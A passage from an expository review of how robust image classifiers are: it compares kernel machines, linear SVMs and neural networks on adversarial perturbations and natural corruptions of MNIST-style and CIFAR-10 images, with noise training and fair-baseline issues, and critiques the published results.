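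The search must stay within a budget, usually a limit on how much any pixel may change. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the search.

### Results on small images

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel machines with fully connected networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet (a much larger 28-layer one). Their kernel machines sum weighted similarities to the training images, with no constant term. Besides the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, they used the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/σ), which depends on the distance instead of its square, so similarity falls more slowly far from the training images. They trained each kernel separately as an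 SVM, by ridge regression and by logistic regression.

They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean images. They then attacked the model with PGD, the stepwise search described earlier, and with a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and kept the lower of the two accuracies. The table shows results under PGD on Fashion-MNIST and on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST.

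| Accuracy (%) | Fashion, clean | Fashion, 8/255 | Fashion, 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
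| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracies of Laplacian ridge regression and LeNet are within half a point of each other on clean images but 39 points apart under worst-case perturbations of size 8/255. On the two-class task of telling T-shirts from bags, the gap between a kernel machine and a fully connected network reached 70 points at 20/255.

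Results on KMNIST are less one-sided. WideResNet outperforms all the kernel machines in the table at 8/255, and the Laplacian machines overtake both networks only at around 20/255. The Gaussian SVM trails LeNet at every perturbation budget up to 40/255. QMNIST, an extended reconstruction of MNIST, shows a similar crossover, with WideResNet ahead of Laplacian ridge regression by about two points at 8/255 and behind it by 14 at 20/255.

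The advantage also shrinks on harder pictures. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as the fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes. Kernel machines beat the fully connected networks on four of them, by at most four points, and LeNet did better than the kernel machines under per-pixel budgets. (The paper also describes kernel machines as consistently more robust than convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which is hard to square with this.)

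Yadav and colleagues don't explain why kernel machines do well. One possible reason is that pixel distances add up over many pixels. Suppose every pixel is black or white, and a test image differs from the nearest training image of the right class in 20 pixels and from the nearest of a wrong class in 50 others. To make the two distances equal, an attacker has to move all 50 pixels by 0.3, or about 77/255. A trained kernel machine combines thousands of images with positive and negative weights, and can be much more fragile than this example suggests.

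### The spread among kernel machines

The choice of kernel machine can matter more than the choice between a kernel machine and a network. On KMNIST at 40/255, Yadav and colleagues report that Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, the Gaussian SVM 16.2% and Gaussian ridge regression 12.5%. LeNet kept 28.0% even after training on worst-case perturbations. Logistic regression's robustness came with lower clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, it scored 87.0% with the Gaussian kernel, compared with 89.6% for the SVM.

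Two of these numbers are uncertain. The detailed results list 3.9% for the Gaussian SVM at 40/255, as in the table above, instead of 16.2%. The 73.4% may belong to a version of logistic regression trained to resist worst-case perturbations, which scored 77.6% at 32/255 and 66.6% at what appears to be 55/255. However, there is some evidence that the 73.4% belongs to the ordinary version. When the researchers searched for the smallest change that would fool each model on each of 423 KMNIST images, the typical change was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for networks trained on worst-case perturbations.

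Even if the numbers are right, they don't isolate the effect of the training rule. The search for the best kernel width covered 0.05 to 6 for ridge regression and the SVM but only 0.5 to 4 for logistic regression, so the three models may also use different kernel widths.

Random-feature models, which Tripuraneni and colleagues analysed, can also serve as a faster approximation to kernel machines on large datasets. With the Gaussian kernel, adding random features steadily raised both clean and robust accuracy. With 50,000 features, one such classifier scored 89.7% on clean Fashion-MNIST images and 42.9% at 8/255, better than LeNet but worse than the Gaussian SVM.

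Yadav and colleagues see this as a challenge to Hassani and Javanmard's theorem that extra features hurt robustness. But that theorem concerns models trained on worst-case perturbations, and these classifiers were trained normally, so both results could hold.

A *recursive feature machine* is a kernel machine that learns its own features. It repeatedly estimates which directions in pixel space affect its score most and stretches the kernel along them. On SVHN, this raised the Gaussian kernel's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its accuracy under worst-case perturbations of size 4/255 from 46.0% to 36.1%.

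### Whether the attacks were strong enough

High robust accuracy can mean either that there are no misclassified images nearby or that the search failed to find one. PGD searches by following the gradient, so it stalls where the model's score is almost flat.

Gradient-based attacks can fail against RBF SVMs when γ is large. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two RBF SVMs on the same two-feature data, with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000. Both classified every test point correctly. From the same two starting points, a gradient search reached the boundary of the SVM with γ = 100, but with γ = 10,000 it moved away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it. On digits and spam emails, a small decrease in γ made the attack's success rate jump.

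Making an image less similar to its own class does not necessarily make it more similar to another, because both class scores can fall together without changing order. A search that follows the ratio of the two scores can work better when there are several classes.

Yadav and colleagues found that narrower Laplacian kernels were generally more robust, but narrowing the kernel is also what made Han and Rubinstein's attacks fail. To check for stalled searches, Yadav and colleagues repeated their attacks with SPSA, which doesn't use the model's own gradients. It estimates the slope of the loss by adding small random patterns to the image and measuring how the loss changes. If misleading gradients had stopped PGD, SPSA should have found more errors.

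SPSA caused fewer errors than PGD on the kernel machines, except on the random-feature version of the Laplacian kernel. Laplacian ridge regression on Fashion-MNIST kept 78.6% accuracy at 8/255 under SPSA and 66.3% under PGD. The random-feature version appeared to keep 84.6% accuracy on KMNIST at 8/255 under PGD, but SPSA reduced this to 30.1%. Its random weights come from a distribution with many extreme values, so some features probably rise and fall with tiny pixel changes, which makes the slope at one point a poor guide to how the score will change as the pixels change further.

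The check makes a simple failure of PGD unlikely for the other models, but it is not conclusive. In most tests SPSA used only 16 random patterns per step, which gives a rough estimate of a slope in 784 dimensions, and like PGD it cannot find a direction on a flat surface. The result for Laplacian logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST looks suspicious because accuracy fell only from 33.8% to 26.0% between 32/255 and 55/255, and accuracy that levels off at large budgets can be a sign of a stalled search. Ridge regression with the same kernel fell to 3.2% at 40/255, so PGD was clearly not stuck on that model.

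Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but they think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. A search that started from a training image of another class and moved towards the test image would check this without relying on the slope of the loss near the test image.

### An earlier finding about SVMs

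In *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) studied linear and kernel classifiers and concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues call this thesis the work closest to theirs and summarise it as finding that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels are not robust. They reply that Laplacian kernels are robust, and that Gaussian kernels are too when properly tuned.

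The reply is reasonable for the Gaussian kernel on Fashion-MNIST, but less so on KMNIST, where their Gaussian SVM did worse than LeNet. It doesn't cover the linear SVM, because a linear kernel has no width to tune. Their comparison also includes no classifier that is linear in the pixels, so it doesn't support choosing a linear baseline for its resistance to worst-case perturbations.

### Worst-case and random changes to a linear classifier

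The worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier can be computed directly. The smallest change that causes an error has length m/‖w‖, the same ratio that set the noise errors in the worked example, and runs along the weight vector. If the limit applies to each pixel instead, the best attack changes every pixel by the full amount in the direction that moves the score toward an error. The classifier then withstands any change per pixel smaller than m/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) prove both limits as exact guarantees in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*.

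In an image with d pixel values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so a random change of length L typically moves the score by only about L‖w‖/√d. To reach the threshold, a random change therefore has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case change, which is 28 times for MNIST and 55 times for CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise of that length causes errors 16% of the time.

Fawzi and colleagues proved the √d relation for linear classifiers in 2015. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. It also derives a factor of √(d/k) for searches restricted to k random directions. On MNIST, searching ten random directions reduces the perturbation length needed to change the label from 28 times the worst-case distance to about nine times.

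For a given image, a linear classifier's chance of error under Gaussian noise and the length of the shortest change that flips its decision both depend on m/‖w‖, so the two measures rank any two linear classifiers in the same order. A limit on how much each pixel can change may reverse that order. For example, one classifier reads a single pixel with value 1 and has a threshold of 0.5, while another adds up 100 pixels, each with value 0.6, and has a threshold of 50. The shortest change that brings the second classifier to its threshold has length 1, compared with 0.5 for the first, but it can also reach its threshold if every pixel changes by only 0.1, while the first needs a change of 0.5 in its one pixel.

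| | One pixel | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus threshold, m | 0.5 | 10 |
| Length of the weights, ‖w‖ | 1 | 10 |
| Sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁ | 1 | 100 |
| Distance to nearest error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors under Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Change per pixel that reaches the threshold | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second classifier makes far fewer errors under noise, because independent noise in 100 pixels mostly cancels out. An attacker can push all 100 pixels the same way, so a budget of 40/255 (0.157) always defeats this classifier but never the first. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that the √d relation also holds for other measures of size if the weight vector is random, but the one-pixel classifier's weights are as far from random as possible.

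### From noise to nearby errors in networks

Ford and colleagues, whose flat-boundary test appears in the worked example, use the same relation to argue that nearby errors are unsurprising. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the copies of a CIFAR-10 image made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the clean image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away.

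A further part of their argument doesn't require a flat boundary. If any model misclassifies a share μ (below one half) of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of those noisy copies lie within

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance, so no other shape of boundary can escape the limit. Keeping errors far from noisy images therefore requires very low error rates under noise. The limit applies to the noisy copies, though, and says nothing directly about the distance from the clean image.

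Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check claims of worst-case robustness. They tested several published defences that appeared to work only because they disrupted gradient searches, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The same test would be useful alongside SPSA for kernel machines.

On MNIST, robustness to worst-case perturbations can fail to carry over to random noise. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on worst-case perturbations. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the ordinary network scored 96.9% and the adversarially trained one 78.2%. When noise turned pixels black at random, they scored 81.4% and 27.5%, respectively. The adversarially trained network, which thresholds its pixels as described earlier, has a boundary that is far from flat. Most of the evidence for kernel machines comes from images in MNIST's format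 and from per-pixel budgets, so good worst-case results for them are weak evidence of robustness even to random noise.

### Fog and shifts

The same problem occurs with photographs. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found that training on worst-case perturbations helped with noise and some kinds of blur but hurt with fog and contrast.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Ordinary training | Training on worst-case perturbations |
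|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 |
| Fog, mildest level | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| Fog, strongest level | 76.6 | 44.2 |

The first four rows average over five severities. Part of the loss on fog reflects lower starting accuracy, since the second network was already eight points behind under the mildest fog. Lower starting accuracy can hardly explain the 32-point gap under the strongest fog.

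Worst-case tests with a small limit on pixel changes also cover some mild corruptions. If a model withstands every change of up to 40/255 per pixel, it also withstands a brightness increase of 0.1. But adding 0.3 to every pixel exceeds the largest limit that Yadav and colleagues used, 55/255 or 0.22. Shifting a digit exceeds it too, because pixels at the edges of a stroke switch between black and white, a change of 1. The kernel machines' robust accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well they handle shifted digits, and since they rely on pixel distances, there is little reason to expect them to do well.

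Pixel changes are also a poor measure of how far an image has been shifted. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues describe a method that searches only shifted, rotated and rescaled versions of an image. It measures the size of each transformation along a path through these versions, rather than by straight-line distance in pixel space.

Shift invariance can make a network less robust to worst-case perturbations. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks were considerably more robust to these perturbations than shift-invariant convolutional networks. Making a convolutional network less shift-invariant increased its robustness.

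The eight-pixel strip shows the same trade-off. Image B is twice as far from the SVM's boundary as from the network's, but only the SVM misclassifies it after a one-pixel shift.

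## Networks trained on corrupted images

Most of the models compared so far were trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones. When the training images also contain enough noise, a neural network learns almost the same rule as a simple linear classifier.

In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST. They replaced each training pixel, with probability p, with a random value between 0 and 1, but kept the labels correct and the test images clean. At p = 0.75, when people can hardly recognise the training images, the networks still correctly classified 80% to 90% of the clean MNIST digits and 70% to 80% of the clean images in the other two sets. At p = 0.8, accuracy was about 70% or more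 on all three sets. It fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, only as p approached 1.

This is possible because noise averages out over many images. Suppose a pixel is white in every clean image of one class and black in every clean image of another. At p = 0.9, its average over the noisy images is 0.55 in the first class and 0.45 in the second. With 5,421 training images in each class, the random replacements move each average by only about 0.004, so the difference is still easy to detect.

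### The nearest-class-mean rule

Near p = 0.9, the networks were about as accurate as a much simpler method, which averages the clean training images of each class and assigns a test image to the class whose average it most resembles. Such a rule is linear in the pixels. If mᵢ is the average image of class i, the squared distance from a test image x is

‖x − mᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2mᵢ·x + ‖mᵢ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the smallest distance belongs to the class with the largest value of

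mᵢ·x − ‖mᵢ‖²/2

This is a linear score with the average image as its weights and −‖mᵢ‖²/2 as its constant.

On the eight-pixel strip from the worked example, each class has one image, which is also the class average. The score for A minus the score for B is (x₃ + x₄ − 1) − (x₃ + x₅ − 1), or x₄ − x₅, which is the linear SVM from that example. A network that noise training had reduced to this rule would misclassify B after a one-pixel shift, as the SVM does.

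Equal accuracy near p = 0.9 is weak evidence that the networks follow this rule. The simple method's accuracy on clean data is fixed, so a network whose accuracy starts above it and falls to 10% must match it at some noise level. Tahmassebpur and colleagues therefore also compared outputs directly, using wider networks with 2,048 units per layer and only 4,000 training images. At p = 0.97, they averaged the outputs of 5,000 networks, 50 for each of 100 noisy versions of the training set. After they applied the same rescaling and offset to all images and classes, these averages matched the linear score almost exactly on all three datasets. Results were similar for five-layer ReLU networks and for Gaussian noise.

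A single network's outputs agree less closely with the linear rule than the averaged outputs do, because they contain random errors that averaging removes. Below about p = 0.9, the networks began to depart from the linear rule, and they outperformed it by more as the noise fell. At p = 0.8, a network therefore does more than compare a test image with class averages.

### Why wide networks reduce to class averages

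Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive the rule for very wide networks trained with squared error. They assume that p is close to 1, that images have many pixels, and that the noise is independent across pixels and images. They also scale every clean image and the noise to mean zero and variance one.

1. As the width grows without limit, training becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. The output for class i is k(x)·K⁻¹yᵢ. Here k(x) lists the similarities between the test image and each training image, K holds the similarities among the training images, and yᵢ is 1 for images of class i and 0 for the others.
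2. In a fully connected network of any depth, these similarities depend on the pixels only through overlaps, meaning the average product of two images' pixel values (or of one image's with itself).
3. At p = 1, the training images contain only noise, so on average any two of them overlap equally. K then has one value along its diagonal and another value everywhere else. Multiplying yᵢ by K⁻¹ only rescales it and adds a constant, which leaves all the images of a class with equal weight.
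4. Now let a small share of the pixels, ε = 1 − p, survive. The average overlap between the clean test image x and a training image xⱼ rises by ε(x·xⱼ)/d, where d is the number of pixels. The overlap between two different training images changes only in proportion to ε², because a pixel has to survive in both.
5. To first order in ε, only the overlaps with the test image matter. Adding them up over the n images of class i, all with equal weight, gives a multiple of x·mᵢ.

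The output for class i is therefore

constant + B ε n x·(mᵢ − m)/d + random error

where m is the average of all training images and B is a positive number that depends on the architecture and the noise. Subtracting m doesn't affect the choice of class, because x·m is the same for all of them. With other scalings of the images or noise, B can be negative, and the lowest score then marks the class whose average fits best.

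This score lacks the term ‖mᵢ‖²/2, so it does not always choose the same class as the nearest-mean rule. For example, suppose two classes of two-pixel images have averages (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the test image is (0.6, 0.2). The second average is nearer to the image, but the first has the larger dot product with it, 0.6 against 0.4. The two rules agree whenever all the class averages have the same length.

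The formula also predicts how much data a network needs. The useful part of the output grows in proportion to εn and the random part in proportion to √(n/d), so their ratio grows as ε√(nd). Quadrupling the number of training images can therefore offset halving the share of surviving pixels. In tests on MNIST at p = 0.97, the squared ratio grew as (nd)^1.03, where nd is the number of training images times the number of pixels. This is close to the predicted power of 1.

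The 128-unit networks in the first experiment do not meet all of these assumptions, because they were narrower, received ordinary pixel values and minimised a different loss. The theory plausibly explains their behaviour at high noise, and tests on wide networks, which fit the assumptions more closely, support it. However, it does not prove that the smaller networks used exactly this rule.

### Linear classifiers that reach the same rule

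A linear SVM can also reduce to class averages. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, prove that this happens for two classes of equal size when the constant C is small enough. Strong regularisation keeps the weights so small that every training image lies inside the margin. Each image then has the largest coefficient that C allows, and the weights become

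w = C Σ yⱼxⱼ = C n (m₊ − m₋)

where yⱼ is now +1 or −1, n is the number of images per class, and m₊ and m₋ are the class averages.

The exact result requires equal class sizes. With one extra point in one class, the weights still point in nearly the same direction, but the constant b grows until the SVM assigns every point to the larger class. The result therefore doesn't cover an SVM that separates one digit from the other nine, which has about nine times as many "no" images as "yes" images. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) extends the connection to kernels. A heavily regularised SVM with an RBF kernel compares a test image's average similarity to each class, which is not a linear rule in the pixels.

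Noise in the training data has a similar effect on a linear classifier. In the two-feature example, it acts like a larger ridge penalty λ. As λ grows, differences between the features' own variances stop mattering and the weights become proportional to the means, 1 and 0.1. Clean accuracy is then 84.4%, compared with 92.1% for the best weights.

A linear classifier and a fully connected network trained on the same extremely noisy images should therefore learn nearly the same rule. Tahmassebpur and colleagues did not train a linear classifier on their noisy images, so this remains a prediction.

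### Matching the training noise to the test noise

Tahmassebpur and colleagues added replacement noise to both the MNIST training digits and the test digits, and varied the two noise levels separately. For each level of test noise, the best training noise was close to the same level, so clean images were not always the best training data. But whatever noise a network had trained on, it did best on clean test digits.

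The suggested training level when the test noise is unknown is about p = 0.65, which gave the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels from 0 to 1. That average gives images with 90% random pixels as much weight as images with 10%. An engineer who expects mostly mild noise should probably train with less noise.

Only some of the training images need to be corrupted. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2025), Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues corrupted between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained an 18-layer ResNet ten times at each setting. When black and white dots replaced a fifth of the pixels in every test image, the network trained on clean images scored about 25%. With the same noise in 10% to 20% of its training images, it scored about 91%, and its accuracy on clean images barely changed. Under strong blur,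 blurring the same share of the training images raised accuracy from about 20% to more than 80%.

These gains are large for such a small change, and with ten runs per setting, they are unlikely to be due to chance. But each network was tested on the same type and strength of corruption it was trained on, so the results only show how well a network can handle a corruption that its designers anticipated.

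### Training on some corruptions and testing on another

Mu and Gilmer trained their plain convolutional network on clean digits, then continued training it on various mixtures of their 31 candidate corruptions. In one experiment, they trained it on 30 of the corruptions and tested it on the one left out. The table shows this result beside those for training on clean digits, on all 31 corruptions, and on the tested corruption alone.

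| Accuracy (%) | Clean digits only | The 30 other corruptions | All 31 corruptions | Only the tested corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| Zigzag | 91.8 | 96.1 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| Scale | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
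| Mean of the 15 in MNIST-C | 90.7 | 92.2 | 97.5 | 99.1 |

Training on 30 other corruptions raised mean accuracy on the 15 test corruptions by only about 1.5 points. (The published averages, 91.2% and 92.6%, include clean digits.) The gain came entirely from translation, where accuracy rose by 31 points. Mean accuracy on the other 14 corruptions fell by 0.6 points, with drops of 16 points on stripe and more than 10 on scale.

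The network scored about 99% on each corruption when it was trained on that corruption. The corrupted images therefore still contained enough information to classify the digits, and the network had enough capacity to use it. Almost all the accuracy lost on shifted digits, for example, was due to the lack of shifted digits in the training data.

Mu and Gilmer don't explain why the results were so uneven or report how much they varied between training runs. The gain on translation is unsurprising, because the other 30 corruptions include rotation, shear and scaling, which also move strokes. They also include full inversion of the pixel values. A network that has learned to classify both ordinary and inverted digits may misclassify an image that is only partly inverted, which could explain the drop in accuracy on the stripe corruption.

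### Similar corruptions help each other

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much the benefit of training on altered images depends on how similar the alterations are to the test corruption. They trained one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine image changes, five geometric and four affecting colour. To compare a training change with a test corruption, they measured how each shifts the last-layer features of a network trained without these changes. For each combination, they drew 100,000 random changes and recorded the distance from the test corruption to the nearest change.

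This distance predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, though the correlation was poor for brightness. Some similarities between corruptions are easy to miss. For example, training on sideways shifts helped with motion blur because the training method overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which made it look blurred. Training images may therefore include effects similar to a corruption even when that corruption was left out by name.

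A few noisy training images are enough to keep a network's error on noise low, which also fits with using the nearest change instead of the average one. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

They then built a new test set from corruptions very different from those in CIFAR-10-C. Training methods designed for robustness did much worse on it, although some still beat ordinary training. More recently, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C by adding computer-generated images and changes of artistic style to the training data. That is an excellent score, but it doesn't show how well the network would handle corruptions unlike those in the benchmark.

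### How far plain noise can help

Training with simple Gaussian noise had given mixed results before Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, that the strength of the noise was crucial. They took networks already trained on clean images and trained them further, adding noise to half the images in each batch. A standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best on both MNIST-C and corrupted ImageNet.

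Training with noise raised mean accuracy on MNIST-C from 86.9% to 92.4%. Accuracy rose from 50% to 91% on fog and from 88% to 98% on brightness, but barely changed on translation, going from 57% to 56%. The gain on fog was large partly because the network started out weak, since Mu and Gilmer's plain network scored 91.7% without any noise training.

By contrast, the noise-trained network of Tibo and colleagues did badly on fog and brightness. Its training noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and clipping may explain why the strength of the noise mattered. After clipping, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 brightens a black background by about 0.04 on average, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 brightens it by about 0.2. The stronger noise therefore also trained the other network on brighter backgrounds, which resemble fog. This explanation is likely but not certain, because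 the two networks also had different architectures.

Noise training did not help with fog on photographs, which have no uniform black background. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet from 39.2% to 49.4%, but accuracy on fog fell from 46% to 44% and accuracy on contrast stayed at 39%. Three of the benchmark's corruptions are kinds of noise, including the Gaussian noise used in training. Without those three, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, about half the overall gain. Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to produce the most harmful noise it could, choosing each pixel's noise independently. Training on that noise added only 0.6 points more on the corruptions other than noise.

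### Giving both models the same corrupted images

Linear classifiers can train on corrupted images too, sometimes at little extra cost. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) describes a way to train them on, in effect, infinitely many corrupted copies without creating any. Suppose each copy loses a random share q of its pixels, and the surviving pixels are divided by 1 − q to keep the average unchanged. The squared error, averaged over all copies, is then

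(y − w·x)² + q/(1 − q) Σ wₖ²xₖ²

The second term penalises large weights on bright pixels, so the classifier spreads its weight over many pixels instead of relying on a few. This penalty made linear classifiers substantially more robust on MNIST digits with randomly blanked pixels, for all three loss functions tested.

*Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) applies the same kind of training to a linear SVM and to a version with one hidden layer. On MNIST, the training helped the linear SVM once more than 10% of the test pixels were missing, and the version with a hidden layer once more than 20% were. The nonlinear model still performed better. The researchers chose the settings for each level of missing pixels on a small validation set with the same level, so both models were tuned in advance to the amount of corruption in the test.

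The models received counts of typical image patches instead of raw pixels. Their results on clean CIFAR-10 images show how misleading an unequal comparison can be.

| Error on clean test images (%) | Ordinary training | Training with deleted features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| SVM with a hidden layer of 40 units | 28.8 | 26.5 |

When both models are trained the same way, the nonlinear model, which has a hidden layer, outperforms the linear SVM by 3.4 points in the first column and 2.6 in the second. The gap would shrink to 0.3 points if only the linear SVM were trained with deleted features, and grow to 5.7 if only the nonlinear model were.

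A fair comparison therefore trains both models on the same corrupted images and tunes both on the same validation data. Their accuracy may still differ. Mu and Gilmer's network reached 99.1% on shifted digits after training on them, but a linear classifier on raw pixels would probably gain far less. On the eight-pixel strip, no linear classifier could label every shifted copy correctly, however many it was trained on.

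## Using a simple model as a baseline or a backup

Researchers include simple classifiers in comparisons like these to get a reference score that a complex model should beat. They also use them to test whether a benchmark is hard, since a deep network has little room to show an advantage on images that a linear classifier already gets right. An engineer may also run a simple model alongside a network as a backup that can take over or raise an alarm when the network fails.

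The evidence required depends on how the simple model is used. Using it as a reference score requires both models' accuracy on each corruption, after equally careful tuning. Using it to test a benchmark requires only the simple model's accuracy, provided someone tried hard to make the model good. Using it as a backup requires a record of which images each model classifies correctly and a signal the engineer can use to decide which model's answer to use.

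### Reference scores that mix clean and corrupted images

Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2021), in *Drop Clause*, tested Tsetlin machines on MNIST-C. A Tsetlin machine learns rules such as "this pixel is white and that one is black", and each rule that matches an image votes for or against a class. The convolutional version checks every rule against every small patch of the image. Drop clause training switches off a random share of the rules in each pass through the data. The reference model was a binarised network, a fully connected network whose weights can take only two values.

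All the models were trained on clean digits. In the test, Sharma and colleagues left each digit clean with probability 0.5 and otherwise applied one of the 15 corruptions at random. Accuracy on this mixture is therefore about halfway between clean and corrupted accuracy, so doubling it and subtracting the clean accuracy estimates the accuracy on corrupted digits alone.

| Accuracy (%) | Tsetlin machine | Tsetlin machine with drop clause | Binarised network |
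|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| Half clean, half corrupted | 88.1 | 91.8 | 85.5 |
| Published drop, in points | 11.2 | 7.7 | 12.8 |
| Corrupted digits only (estimated) | 76.9 | 84.1 | 72.8 |
| Drop on corrupted digits (estimated) | 22.4 | 15.4 | 25.5 |

The mixture makes all three models look about twice as robust as they were. It also makes the Tsetlin machine with drop clause, at 91.8%, look misleadingly close to Mu and Gilmer's plain convolutional network, which has a published average of 91.2%. On corrupted digits alone, the plain network scored 90.7%, more than six points above the estimate for the Tsetlin machine.

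There are no results for individual corruptions. Each corruption affects only one test digit in 30, so the 1.6-point difference between the drops of 11.2 and 12.8 could come entirely from one corruption on which the network lost 47 points more than the Tsetlin machine. Translation is an obvious candidate, because the Tsetlin machine is convolutional and the network is fully connected. If so, the difference would come from convolution and have little to do with logical rules.

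### Scaling the noise to the dataset

Comparisons across datasets have another difficulty, since noise that is mild for one dataset may be severe for another. In 2022, Siedel, Vock and colleagues, in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, proposed a measure that sets the noise level from the data. They call it minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR), and compute it in three steps:

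1. Find the two images with different labels that are closest together, and call half their distance ε.
2. Add uniform random noise of size at most ε to every test image.
3. Compute MSCR = (noisy accuracy − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy.

Noise of this size cannot move an image more than halfway toward any image of another class. A classifier could therefore, in principle, avoid every error the noise causes, and MSCR measures the accuracy lost to these avoidable errors. For CIFAR-10, the noise size ε is 0.106, or 27 of 255 brightness steps, when distance is defined as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

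In the eight-pixel strip from the worked example, images A and B differ by 1 at two pixels, so ε is 0.5. Noise between −0.5 and 0.5 cannot push the linear SVM's score past zero, so its MSCR is 0. The small network misclassifies A 12.5% of the time and B 36% of the time, so its MSCR is −24%. But the SVM still fails when the strip moves by one pixel, which MSCR does not measure.

Siedel and colleagues tested only a few types of model. On two-dimensional data, a random forest trained without noise had an MSCR of −0.13%. A nearest-neighbour classifier did better, and continued to do so as long as the training noise was small enough to leave the classes mostly separate. On CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network with different amounts of noise.

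| Largest training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise up to ε | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 (ε) | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The last network has the best MSCR, but it is about four points worse than the two above it on noisy images and worse on clean ones too. The value of ε depends on a single pair of images, so one duplicated photograph with two different labels would reduce it to zero. In these experiments, accuracy declined steadily as the noise passed ε, with no distinct change near that level.

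The models did not include a linear classifier or an SVM, so these results can't show how such models compare with networks. A comparison that includes them could reasonably report MSCR alongside the two accuracies used to calculate it.

### Testing whether a benchmark is hard

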